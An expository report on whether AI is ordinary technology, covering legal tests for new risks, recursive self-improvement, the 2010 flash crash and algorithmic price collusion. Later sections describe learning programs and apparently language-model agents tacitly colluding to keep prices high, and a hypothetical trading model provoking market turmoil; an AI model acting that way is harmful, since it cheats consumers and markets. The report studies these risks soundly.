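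*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, grants that the essay it criticises may be right about the pace of adoption but denies that this makes AI normal. On this view, slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting AI rather than the technology itself. The critique also prefers to compare AI with smartphones, search and social media, which took years to spread, rather than with the personal computer, as the essay does. Its most interesting objection is that an argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out ever recognising a change larger than all previous ones.

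A related worry is that the thesis is hard to refute, since it fits both slow and fast progress in what AI can do. The guide comes close to agreeing when it describes the thesis as almost tautological in many readers' minds, calls it a "very weak claim", and says that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it. The thesis still claims that a long causal chain connects a capability to its social effects, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

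Narayanan and Kapoor also make some predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Their original essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is some evidence against the second prediction but does not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily.

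Neither prediction is about whether institutions can cope with a particular system. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement. It seems best to expect ordinary disruption by default, and to ask what evidence from a specific case would overturn that expectation.

### What lawyers mean by a new problem

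In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses describes novelty more precisely by distinguishing four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change.

A technology may create a need for new rules to ban, restrict, encourage or coordinate its use. Radio needed rules to coordinate its use because stations that choose their own frequencies interfere with each other. In other cases, existing rules might apply, but people are unsure how. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones in the United States, where liability was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration set out rules in 2016.

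Old rules may also cover too much or too little. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written for heavy steam engines, required somebody to walk in front of the vehicle, and it still applied to light motor cars in the mid-1890s. The law on forgery covered too little. In 1988 the House of Lords held that two men who had used other people's passwords to enter British Telecom's Prestel computer service had not committed forgery. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

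Finally, a rule may become obsolete because the reason for it no longer holds or because enforcing it is no longer worthwhile. For example, if a bank's regulator had made a rule accepting a matching voice as proof of identity, voice copying would have removed the reason for it.

People describe all four problems as the law failing to keep up, but only a need for new rules, or an old rule that covers too little, implies that the law doesn't cover the harm. A single court judgment may resolve uncertainty. An over-broad or obsolete rule can be a nuisance without leaving anybody unprotected.

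### Tests for a break with the past

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI as a whole still follows the pattern of earlier technologies. It does so if:

- simple trends continue to predict how well models perform;
- systems do not materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight;
- audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm;
- computing, energy and data still limit progress;
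- labour markets, education and law adapt within years and are not overwhelmed within months.

Makrehchi thinks most uses of AI fit the ordinary pattern, with some risk of an extreme break, but does not work through the tests one by one. The tests of forecasting, self-improvement and resources concern the development of AI. They are little help in judging a task-specific system, which could overwhelm an institution even if the system's technology had not changed for ten years. The other two tests, whether oversight works and whether society adapts, are more useful here.

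However, the timescales in the final test are too short. Workers' compensation took decades rather than years, yet industrial accidents did not overwhelm the law within months. Makrehchi also argues that no past event was a true singularity, since institutions eventually absorbed even the Black Death and nuclear weapons, but this is a very low standard. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population, and a government would want to know about a risk like that even if governments were sure to survive it.

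### Acceleration in narrow capabilities

A break might also occur in some fields and not in others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing from outside. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. In their model, progress in algorithms accelerates if

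a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements is a, the effect of narrow capabilities on that rate is b, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on narrow capabilities is c. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total, a + bc, is 0.8 and growth slows. Raising b to 0.9 gives 1.12, and growth accelerates.

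The condition does not require broad capabilities. AI could therefore improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, games and mathematics, while improving slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all tasks, though gains in the narrow tasks might lead to gains in others.

They do not think a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. By their rough calibration, that would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, to raise research productivity by 15%. They estimate 9% for recent models, based on a survey of engineers that they think very likely exaggerates the gain.

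Even a real acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.1, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Further improvements to that process can't bring the total below 1 unless the other process also improves.

This argument uses "narrow" differently from "task-specific". A general-purpose model can have a narrow skill in proving theorems, while a system that scores benefit claims does one job but may run for years before anyone knows whether its predictions were right. The argument can still help institutions guess where they will get the least warning. They should probably worry most about tasks where software can test its own answers and try again thousands of times. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that rapid acceleration might leave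 institutions behind, but they have not measured this.

### The four tests

The four tests below draw on these arguments. For example, the legal fit test comes from Bennett Moses. The tests for control failure and speed narrow Makrehchi's questions about oversight and absorption to a single system. The combination is original to this reference, and nobody has validated it.

| Test | Evidence that would pass it | Evidence that would fail it |
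|---|---|---|
| **Dependence:** would the harm have reached this scale without the system? | Harm rises well beyond what people managed with older tools, and comparable places without the system see no such rise | People caused similar harm on a similar scale by other means |
| **Control failure:** did a working safeguard stop working because of it? | The safeguard demonstrably worked before, and investigators can explain how the system defeated it | The safeguard never worked, still works, or failed for an unrelated reason |
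| **Legal fit:** did existing law lack a place for it? | Courts or regulators tried to apply existing law and could not reach the conduct | Existing law covers the conduct, even if a court first had to settle how |
| **Speed:** did it outrun those responsible for stopping it? | Serious harm occurred before a competent authority could have noticed and acted | The authority had enough warning and time but did not use them |

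Whether a risk depends on the AI system is the hardest thing to establish, because nobody can observe the same society without the system. Researchers can compare banks or countries that adopted it at different times, but adopters may differ in other ways. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison when they say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already widely available online. Their argument depends on the assumption that AI adds little to what people could already find.

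Control failure includes the loss of safeguards that nobody designed, such as the difficulty of imitating a stranger's voice. But any useful tool removes some obstacle, and a critic can always call that obstacle a safeguard in hindsight. An obstacle should count as a safeguard only if there is evidence that somebody relied on it, such as a bank's written procedure for identifying callers.

A failed prosecution is better evidence of a gap in the law than a new statute is, since legislatures sometimes ban what is already illegal. Gaps can also differ between countries, so an AI system may expose one in British law but not in American law.

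The speed test requires distinguishing an authority that could not act in time from one that could have but did not. If a harm becomes serious in two days and the fastest competent response would take a week, the authority could not have acted in time. If the harm takes two years to become serious and the authority ignores complaints throughout, the failure is ordinary negligence. Deciding what a competent authority would have done involves some of the same judgement that critics disliked in Ogburn's choice of start dates.

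A reasonable rule is to speak of a new risk category only if a harm passes the dependence test, the safeguard test, and at least one of the other two. Just counting passes would be misleading because the tests have different roles. If a harm fails on dependence, the system did not cause its scale, and the other answers matter much less. If every important safeguard still works, existing institutions can cope.

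### The motor car and email spam

In August 1896, Bridget Driscoll became the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a car in Britain. Road deaths in Britain reached 7,343 in 1934. Horse-drawn traffic also killed people, but it probably could not have killed this many, so the car passes the dependence test. It also at least partly passes the control failure test, because pedestrians had relied on traffic being slow enough to avoid.

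The other tests give less reason to call the car a new kind of risk. Courts could already deal with negligence and manslaughter, and an 1861 statute made it a crime to injure somebody by furious driving. Parliament also had plenty of time to respond. It introduced registration and driving licences from 1904, required insurance in 1930 and made new drivers take a test from 1935. It abolished the speed limit for cars in 1930, then imposed a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas five years later. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety to be the manufacturer's responsibility. By these tests the car was ordinary disruption, even though it was killing more than 7,000 people a year.

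Spam has a similar profile. A salesman at Digital Equipment Corporation sent one of the first examples in 1978, to about 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Spam depends on email for its scale, and it avoided the price of a stamp, which had been a safeguard even though few people had thought of it as one.

Existing law could be applied to spam, though it was an awkward fit. In 1997 a federal court in Ohio ordered the bulk mailer Cyber Promotions to stop sending advertisements to CompuServe's customers, relying on the old law against interfering with other people's property. Congress passed a specific law, the CAN-SPAM Act, in 2003. The mail providers responsible for handling spam were also eventually able to keep up with it, because they controlled the inbox and could keep improving their filters. By the security company Kaspersky's count, spam was still nearly half of all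 email in 2024, but most users see very little of it.

Someone who applied the tests in 1996, before that judgment and before good filters existed, might reasonably have called spam a new risk category. Any conclusion should therefore be dated, because later evidence can reverse it.

### When scale becomes kind

Radio interference was a new kind of harm because nobody could have caused it before radio. Spam was a cheaper form of an old nuisance, since advertisers already sent unwanted letters. Fraud with a copied voice is also an old kind of harm, because human mimics could already deceive people. But existing safeguards may still fail against an old kind of harm, because some of them work only while the harm is expensive to cause.

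For a spammer, the expected profit from one message is

(p × v) − c

where p is the chance of a sale, v is the profit from a sale before the cost of sending, and c is the cost of sending the message. Kanich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, took over part of a network of infected computers and measured the response to its advertisements. Nearly 350 million messages for a pharmacy produced 28 attempted purchases, or one in 12.5 million. The average purchase was close to $100. Even if all of that were profit, a message would be worth $0.000008. A letter that cost 20 cents to send would lose money 25,000 times over, so nobody would post one. Once the cost of a message falls below its tiny expected return, it pays to send as many as possible.

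Defenders have a threshold too. Suppose a fraud office can investigate 100 complaints a day and receives 90, so it has no lasting backlog. If complaints rise to 110 a day, an increase of only 22%, the backlog grows by 10 cases every day until the office hires more staff, works faster or drops some cases. The office can no longer investigate every complaint, even though they are all of a familiar type.

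For practical purposes, a difference in scale becomes a difference in kind when it crosses such a threshold and people cannot easily restore the earlier situation. With spam, mail filters did restore it, by making each message much less likely to reach anyone. If the fraud office could have investigated 2,000 complaints a day, a tenfold rise from 90 would have given it more work but stayed within its capacity.

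## Automated trading and the crash of 6 May 2010

A stock market has a threshold much like the fraud office's. Traders are willing to buy only so many shares near the current price, and anyone who sells more than that pushes the price down until new buyers appear. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, automated selling in the United States passed this threshold. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 of them in about a minute and a half. Schapiro (2010) gave these figures to the Senate two weeks later, in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading.

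### From specialists to software

Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so a market needs market makers, who buy from sellers and sell to buyers as they arrive. A market maker might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, earning a penny on each share it buys and resells. The risk is that only sellers arrive, leaving the market maker with thousands of shares while the price falls.

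Specialists on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange used to have a duty to keep quoting prices. A witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that they had been replaced by computers in the exchanges' own data centres, which earn a small fraction of a penny per share on very large volumes. Firms that use such computers to trade on their own account are called high-frequency traders. At an SEC roundtable in June 2010, officials said that some people believed these firms did half or more of all trading.

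Most of these firms could stop trading at any time. Schapiro said in InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders* that the specialists' obligations had "fallen by the wayside". The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a panel that advised the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), blamed their decline on competition between exchanges. It also said the new markets had lowered trading costs, but thought they were fragile when prices moved quickly.

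The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) launched it in 1997 as a fully electronic contract, and no trader was required to keep offering to buy and sell it.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled traders that morning. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

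At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs what followed. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its summary. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the target for the next minute was 900. If volume trebled, the target rose to 2,700, even if the extra trading came from people passing the same contracts around.

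High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all in those minutes, and the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The E-mini's price fell by 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same time, which pushed down share prices too.

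In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The control is triggered when pending stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level) could push the price outside a fixed range. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with bringing buyers back, which is plausible, though nobody can know what would have happened without it.

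Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Market makers' systems had paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some suspected that the price data were wrong. Others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, or worried that the exchanges would cancel one side of their trades. Many firms offered worse prices or withdrew from the market.

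Some orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", offers to buy for as little as a penny that market makers had posted only to satisfy a formal duty to quote. One stock opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities that had been made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. About 70% of the securities with falls that large were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. The exchanges did not cancel trades below the 60% threshold, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half price got nothing back.

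### Why the market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading

After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges agreed to halt trading simultaneously if the Dow fell far enough. By 2010 the thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% from the previous day's close. A 10% fall halted trading for an hour if it came before 2:00 p.m. and for half an hour if it came between 2:00 and 2:30. After 2:30 it did not halt trading.

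The Dow's lowest point, at 2:47, was 9.16% below the previous close, which was short of the first threshold for a trading halt. Reaching that threshold would not have stopped trading so late in the day, when only a 20% fall could. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee noted that the length of the halts partly reflected how long the New York Stock Exchange needed to reopen after one, and recommended much shorter halts that could start later in the day.

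The New York exchange also had its own brake, which switched a share from automatic to manual trading after a large price move so that a person could look for buyers. But other exchanges went on trading the same share automatically. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported that some people thought the brake had attracted buyers, while others thought it had sent sell orders to exchanges with fewer buyers.

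### Disputed causes

The regulators' staff gave most weight to the large sell order in a nervous market. Their best evidence is a comparison with an earlier sale by the same company. For that sale, the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the whole order in about 20 minutes.

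FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported Waddell & Reed's reply that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbed such orders easily. This comparison is misleading because total volume includes contracts that fast traders passed back and forth within seconds. The number of contracts that buyers were willing to keep is more relevant. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those buying to keep took only about 50,000.

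But the staff's own figures raise a problem for their explanation. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, at more than twice that pace, while the price was rising. So the order can't have been enough to cause a crash by itself. It also mattered that so few people were willing to buy in the minutes before 2:45.

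Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied that willingness in *The Flash Crash*, using records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts over four days. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower intermediaries as market makers. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000 unless other buyers arrived quickly. The market makers responded to price changes differently during the crash than on the three previous days, but the high-frequency traders did not.

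Kirilenko and colleagues softened their judgement of the fast traders between versions of their paper. In 2011 they wrote that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, and in 2014 they still said that the fast traders had contributed. In the abstract of the published version, they say only that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change during the crash. These statements are compatible, because a habit of selling whenever holdings reach a few thousand contracts is harmless while other people are buying but can worsen a crash when they are not.

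A third explanation emerged in April 2015, when American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC said his program had kept large fake sell orders near the E-mini's price for more than two hours on 6 May. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time already served and a year of home confinement.

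His guilty plea does not prove that he caused the crash. He had switched his program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The fake orders might have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, which would make him one contributor to a thin market. The speed of the fall still seems impossible to explain without a program that had no price limit and fast traders who could hold only small positions.

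### Price events too fast for people

People could watch the crash as it happened. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked instead for price movements too fast for anyone to react to. They searched share prices from several exchanges between 2006 and 2011, recorded to the millisecond. They counted an event when the price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or roughly 12 to 15 per trading day.

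Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events that lasted a second or more followed a power law, a statistical pattern also found in price changes over longer periods. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the pattern stopped holding at around 950 milliseconds for upward spikes and 650 for crashes, which is about how long a chess grandmaster takes to notice that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that below these times the market enters an all-machine phase, in which people no longer influence prices.

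Their model explains the change by crowding. Each of N traders picks a strategy based on whether the last m price changes were up or down, which allows for 2^(m+1) different strategies. Crowding depends on the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) / N

Very fast software has little time to process past prices, so m is small. If m is 3, 100 traders share only 16 strategies (η = 0.16). If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and few traders make the same move by coincidence (η ≈ 10). Price swings grow in proportion to N in the crowded case, so quadrupling the number of traders quadruples the swings. In the uncrowded case, the same increase at most doubles them, because many of the orders cancel out.

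Johnson and colleagues infer from the speed of the events that machines caused them. This inference is weak because they had no data on who was trading, and they accept that other explanations are possible. A person can cause a very fast event with one click if the order is large enough to use up all the offers near the current price. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, cite earlier work by their group which found that single large orders triggered 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008.

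In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed market rules instead. An American exchange must normally pass an order on if another exchange is showing a better price. An "intermarket sweep order" is exempt because its sender promises to send orders for the better prices elsewhere at the same time. But the rules protect only the single best price on each exchange, so a large sweep order can trade at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones remain available on another. If this explanation is right, changing the rules could prevent many mini flash crashes without removing any automated traders.

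Henrichs and colleagues applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded American stocks in each year and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. On 28 January 2021 alone there were 492, nearly all in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet against a stock rush to buy it back. Without that day, the 2021 total is still 84% higher than the 2014 total, though the two lists of stocks differ slightly.

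The biggest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell usually widened beforehand. Henrichs and colleagues infer that traders cancel their offers, leaving few near the current price, so the next order trades at a price far from the last one. Either a person or a program could cancel the offers or send the order. They found a similar pattern in all the years they compared, although trading became almost entirely automated over that time. This counts against the idea of a distinct machine-only phase, but they did not have the full record of orders needed to confirm the mechanism.

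They also measured recovery, meaning what percentage of each price move had reversed after a given number of trades. If a share falls from $100 to $99 and then trades at $99.60, it has recovered 60%. Most prices at first stayed at the extreme they had reached, but a few bounced back after one trade. Whether a price would recover almost fully or only partly was usually settled within 50 to 100 trades.

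Simultaneous crashes are more worrying for the market as a whole. Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, looked for sudden one-minute price jumps in 300 Nasdaq stocks between 2017 and 2020. When only a few stocks jumped together, they were mostly volatile and thinly traded. Groups of more than about five typically included heavily traded companies such as Apple and Microsoft. Turiel and Aste suggest that fast traders who trade many stocks withdraw from all of them at once after reaching a common risk limit. The firms' behaviour on 6 May 2010 fits this explanation, but Turiel and Aste did not observe individual traders, and important news would also move the largest companies' stocks together.

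### Pauses and price bands

In June 2010, about five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. By September the rule covered the Russell 1000, a wider index, and many ETFs. The SEC also banned stub quotes. But the trial rule did nothing to prevent mistaken trades, and a single one could trigger a pause.

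The SEC therefore replaced the trial rule with price bands, known as limit up/limit down, which took effect in April 2013. The bands are 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes for large companies, and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares average $100, they cannot trade below $95 or above $105. Trading continues within the band and pauses only if the price gets stuck at the edge. Both percentages double near the open and close of trading, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

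The thresholds for market-wide halts also changed, to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, with most halts lasting 15 minutes. Slides by SEC and CFTC (2010) staff show the index down 8.58% at its low on 6 May, so these rules would have stopped trading that day. But the halt would have come at about the time the futures were starting to recover.

The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening after Chinese shares slumped. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 securities, many of them ETFs. A market maker values an ETF by adding up the prices of the shares inside it, which is difficult when some of them are not trading. Several ETFs fell much further than the shares they held. The bands had prevented trades at a penny, but repeated halts kept away the traders who would normally have corrected the prices.

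In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and each time the exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes and reopened without a repeat of the 2010 crash. In June 2024 a fault in the feed that publishes the price bands briefly allowed trades that the bands normally prevent, and Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each traded at $185.10.

European markets had no equivalent system covering every exchange in May 2022. That month, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but its software sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the rest, and Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%.

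### Fixed rules and learning systems

The program that Waddell & Reed used followed one simple rule. Much of the other trading software in 2010 also worked by fixed rules, such as a limit on holdings or an instruction to stop after a large price move. This report counts such software as task-specific AI for the same reason that it counts an old credit-scoring formula, though many people would reasonably not call it AI. The crash is therefore good evidence about what happens when fast automated systems interact, but it is not evidence about systems that learn their own strategies and does not show that those systems are dangerous.

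A trading system trained on past crashes could learn to slow its selling when buyers disappear. But a crash involving learned strategies might be harder to explain, because there may be no written rule to find. Investigators needed nearly five months to explain 20 minutes of trading in 2010, even though people had written the software's rules.

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Similar behaviour under stress does not require learning, since many firms' systems stopped together in 2010. A model that provokes turmoil would be new, but the committee did not report observing one. In a survey of British financial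 firms published by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024, only 2% of AI uses made fully autonomous decisions.

### The dates and the tests

| Date | Automated trading in American shares |
|---|---|
| Capability | Mid-2000s at the latest; no single demonstration marks it |
| First harm | 6 May 2010 for the whole market; smaller events go back to at least 2006 |
| First rule | June 2010, with pauses for individual shares |
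| Effective control | March 2020, provisionally, for market-wide crashes; ETFs had still suffered badly in 2015 |

The first rule came about five weeks after the first market-wide harm, and the price bands just under three years after. Almost ten years passed before another crisis was severe enough to test the market-wide halts.

The crash probably passed the **dependence** test, because a fall and recovery within minutes depended on automation. The same company had earlier sold as many contracts over several hours without a similar collapse. Human traders could also cause a crash, and the Dow's 22.6% fall on 19 October 1987 was much larger.

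The crash partly passes the **control failure** test. Automatic trading on other exchanges bypassed the New York Stock Exchange's manual brake, and the market-wide circuit breaker suited a slower market. However, the CME's automatic pause worked, and the specialists' duties had disappeared mainly because of competition between exchanges. Human market makers had not been fully reliable either. Some dealers stopped answering their telephones during the 1987 crash.

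In legal terms, the crash was not a new kind of risk, because existing law could deal with it. The exchanges could already cancel trades made at absurd prices, and the SEC approved new trading pauses under its existing powers. Congress did not ban spoofing by name until July 2010, but prosecutors could still charge the trader Navinder Sarao with wire fraud.

The crash meets the speed criterion. Its steepest fall lasted less than five minutes, and no official could have understood it and intervened in that time. Only a control already in place could have worked.

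The May 2010 crash narrowly qualified as a new category of risk, though there is some doubt about whether controls failed. As of 2026, market-wide crashes in American shares no longer qualify, because the exchanges have automatic halts that work fast enough.

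## Pricing software and collusion without an agreement

The trading programs of May 2010 reacted to one another for minutes, but programs that set the price of petrol or a flat can do so for years. The worry is that these programs will keep prices high together, as a cartel would, even though their owners have never spoken. Such software is already common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites figures showing that more than a third of the sellers in a 2015 sample of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices.

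### Why cartel law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of America's Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The European Union's equivalent covers agreements and "concerted practices". Neither law bans high prices in themselves. Two petrol stations on the same road can see each other's prices. If each owner leaves the price unchanged because they expect the other to match any cut, neither has broken the law. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) distinguishes it from explicit collusion, in which firms deal with each other directly and agree on a price.

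One reason for the distinction is that a judge can order competitors to stop meeting, but can hardly order a station owner to ignore a rival's posted prices. Another, according to Calvano and colleagues, is that authorities think people find tacit collusion extremely difficult, which might not hold when software sets the prices.

When sellers agree to fix prices, they form an ordinary cartel, and software changes little beyond giving them better tools. Bichler and colleagues describe one such case, in which British investigators found that online poster sellers had formed a cartel and used simple pricing programs to carry it out on Amazon.

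### A pricing game with numbers

Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day when they compete and €150 when both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other for a day, it takes most of the customers and earns €200. The next day, the other station permanently returns to the competitive price, and each earns €100 a day from then on.

Let δ be the value today of one euro earned tomorrow. An owner who keeps the price high earns a stream of profits worth 150/(1 − δ). One who undercuts gets 200 + 100δ/(1 − δ). The high price is stable if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

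δ ≥ (200 − 150) / (200 − 100) = 0.5

At a δ of 0.9, keeping the price high is worth €1,500 and undercutting €1,100. At 0.3 the figures are €214 and €243, so the owner undercuts.

The threshold usually rises with the number of firms. It is about 0.4 in the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues simulated. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a four-firm version in which each firm earns 0.08 under competition and 0.20 at the monopoly price, while a firm that undercuts the other three earns 0.34. Those profits give a threshold of 0.54.

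Real owners pass this test easily. Even if a euro next year is worth only 95 cents now, δ from one day to the next is above 0.999. If patience were the only obstacle, nearly every pair of petrol stations would collude. It is harder for owners to settle on a price, and on a response to cheating, without discussing either. The competitive price is also stable, as are many prices in between.

### Programs that learn to punish

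Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could solve that problem by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of what it expects to earn, now and later, from each possible price in each situation. Their two firms chose from 15 prices, and a "situation" was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 cells in the table. After each period, the program updates one cell:

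new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate. In the petrol station example, with a δ of 0.9 and an α of 0.15, if a cell's value is 1,000, the day's profit is 150 and the best cell in the next situation is also 1,000, the new value is 0.85 × 1,000 + 0.15 × (150 + 0.9 × 1,000), or 1,007.5. The programs choose prices at random at first, then rely more and more on the table. They start with no information about the market and can't communicate.

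Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at each setting and measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is full monopoly. The average profit was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in the setting they studied most closely. In the petrol example, 85% would be €142.50 a day for each station.

High profits could mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing a chance to undercut each other. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases both prices had returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. This punishment is milder than the permanent price war in the petrol example. A permanent price war would work poorly for these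 programs because a random experiment would eventually trigger it.

They also tested conditions in which collusion should be impossible. When they made the programs short-sighted, with a δ of 0.35, the gain dropped to 16%, much of which could come from the gaps between the available prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival for undercutting them, also priced almost competitively. These results make it hard to dismiss the main finding as bad learning. Adding competitors weakened collusion but did not end it. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

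### Is the learning too slow to matter?

At a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. Each period has to last long enough for customers to respond to the price. If the programs set prices once an hour, settling would take about 97 years.

Calvano and colleagues answer that profits begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. Their own results weaken the argument about simulation. When they gave each trained program a new partner, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and others in which collusion broke down once programs moved from the training environment to a different market. Bichler and colleagues also note that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

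Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, sped up learning by replacing the table with neural networks, so that a program which learns something about a price of 1.80 also revises its estimates for 1.79 and 1.81. High prices emerged within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour. A pricing system could plausibly stay in use that long, but few firms would wait six years for one to start working. The average gain was only about 30%, and undercutting was unprofitable in just 36% of Frick's tests. The 36% is hard to interpret, because the share was 41% early in training, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little to gain from undercutting. When undercutting was profitable, the gain was usually tiny.

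Language models may avoid the delay altogether, probably because their training text contains a lot about pricing. Lee put cheap models from four companies in charge of four competing firms for 200 rounds, which would take just over eight days at one price an hour. The models were given a short instruction to maximise long-run profit. Firms in markets run entirely by Claude models earned 79% of the possible gain from monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms in GPT markets earned none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

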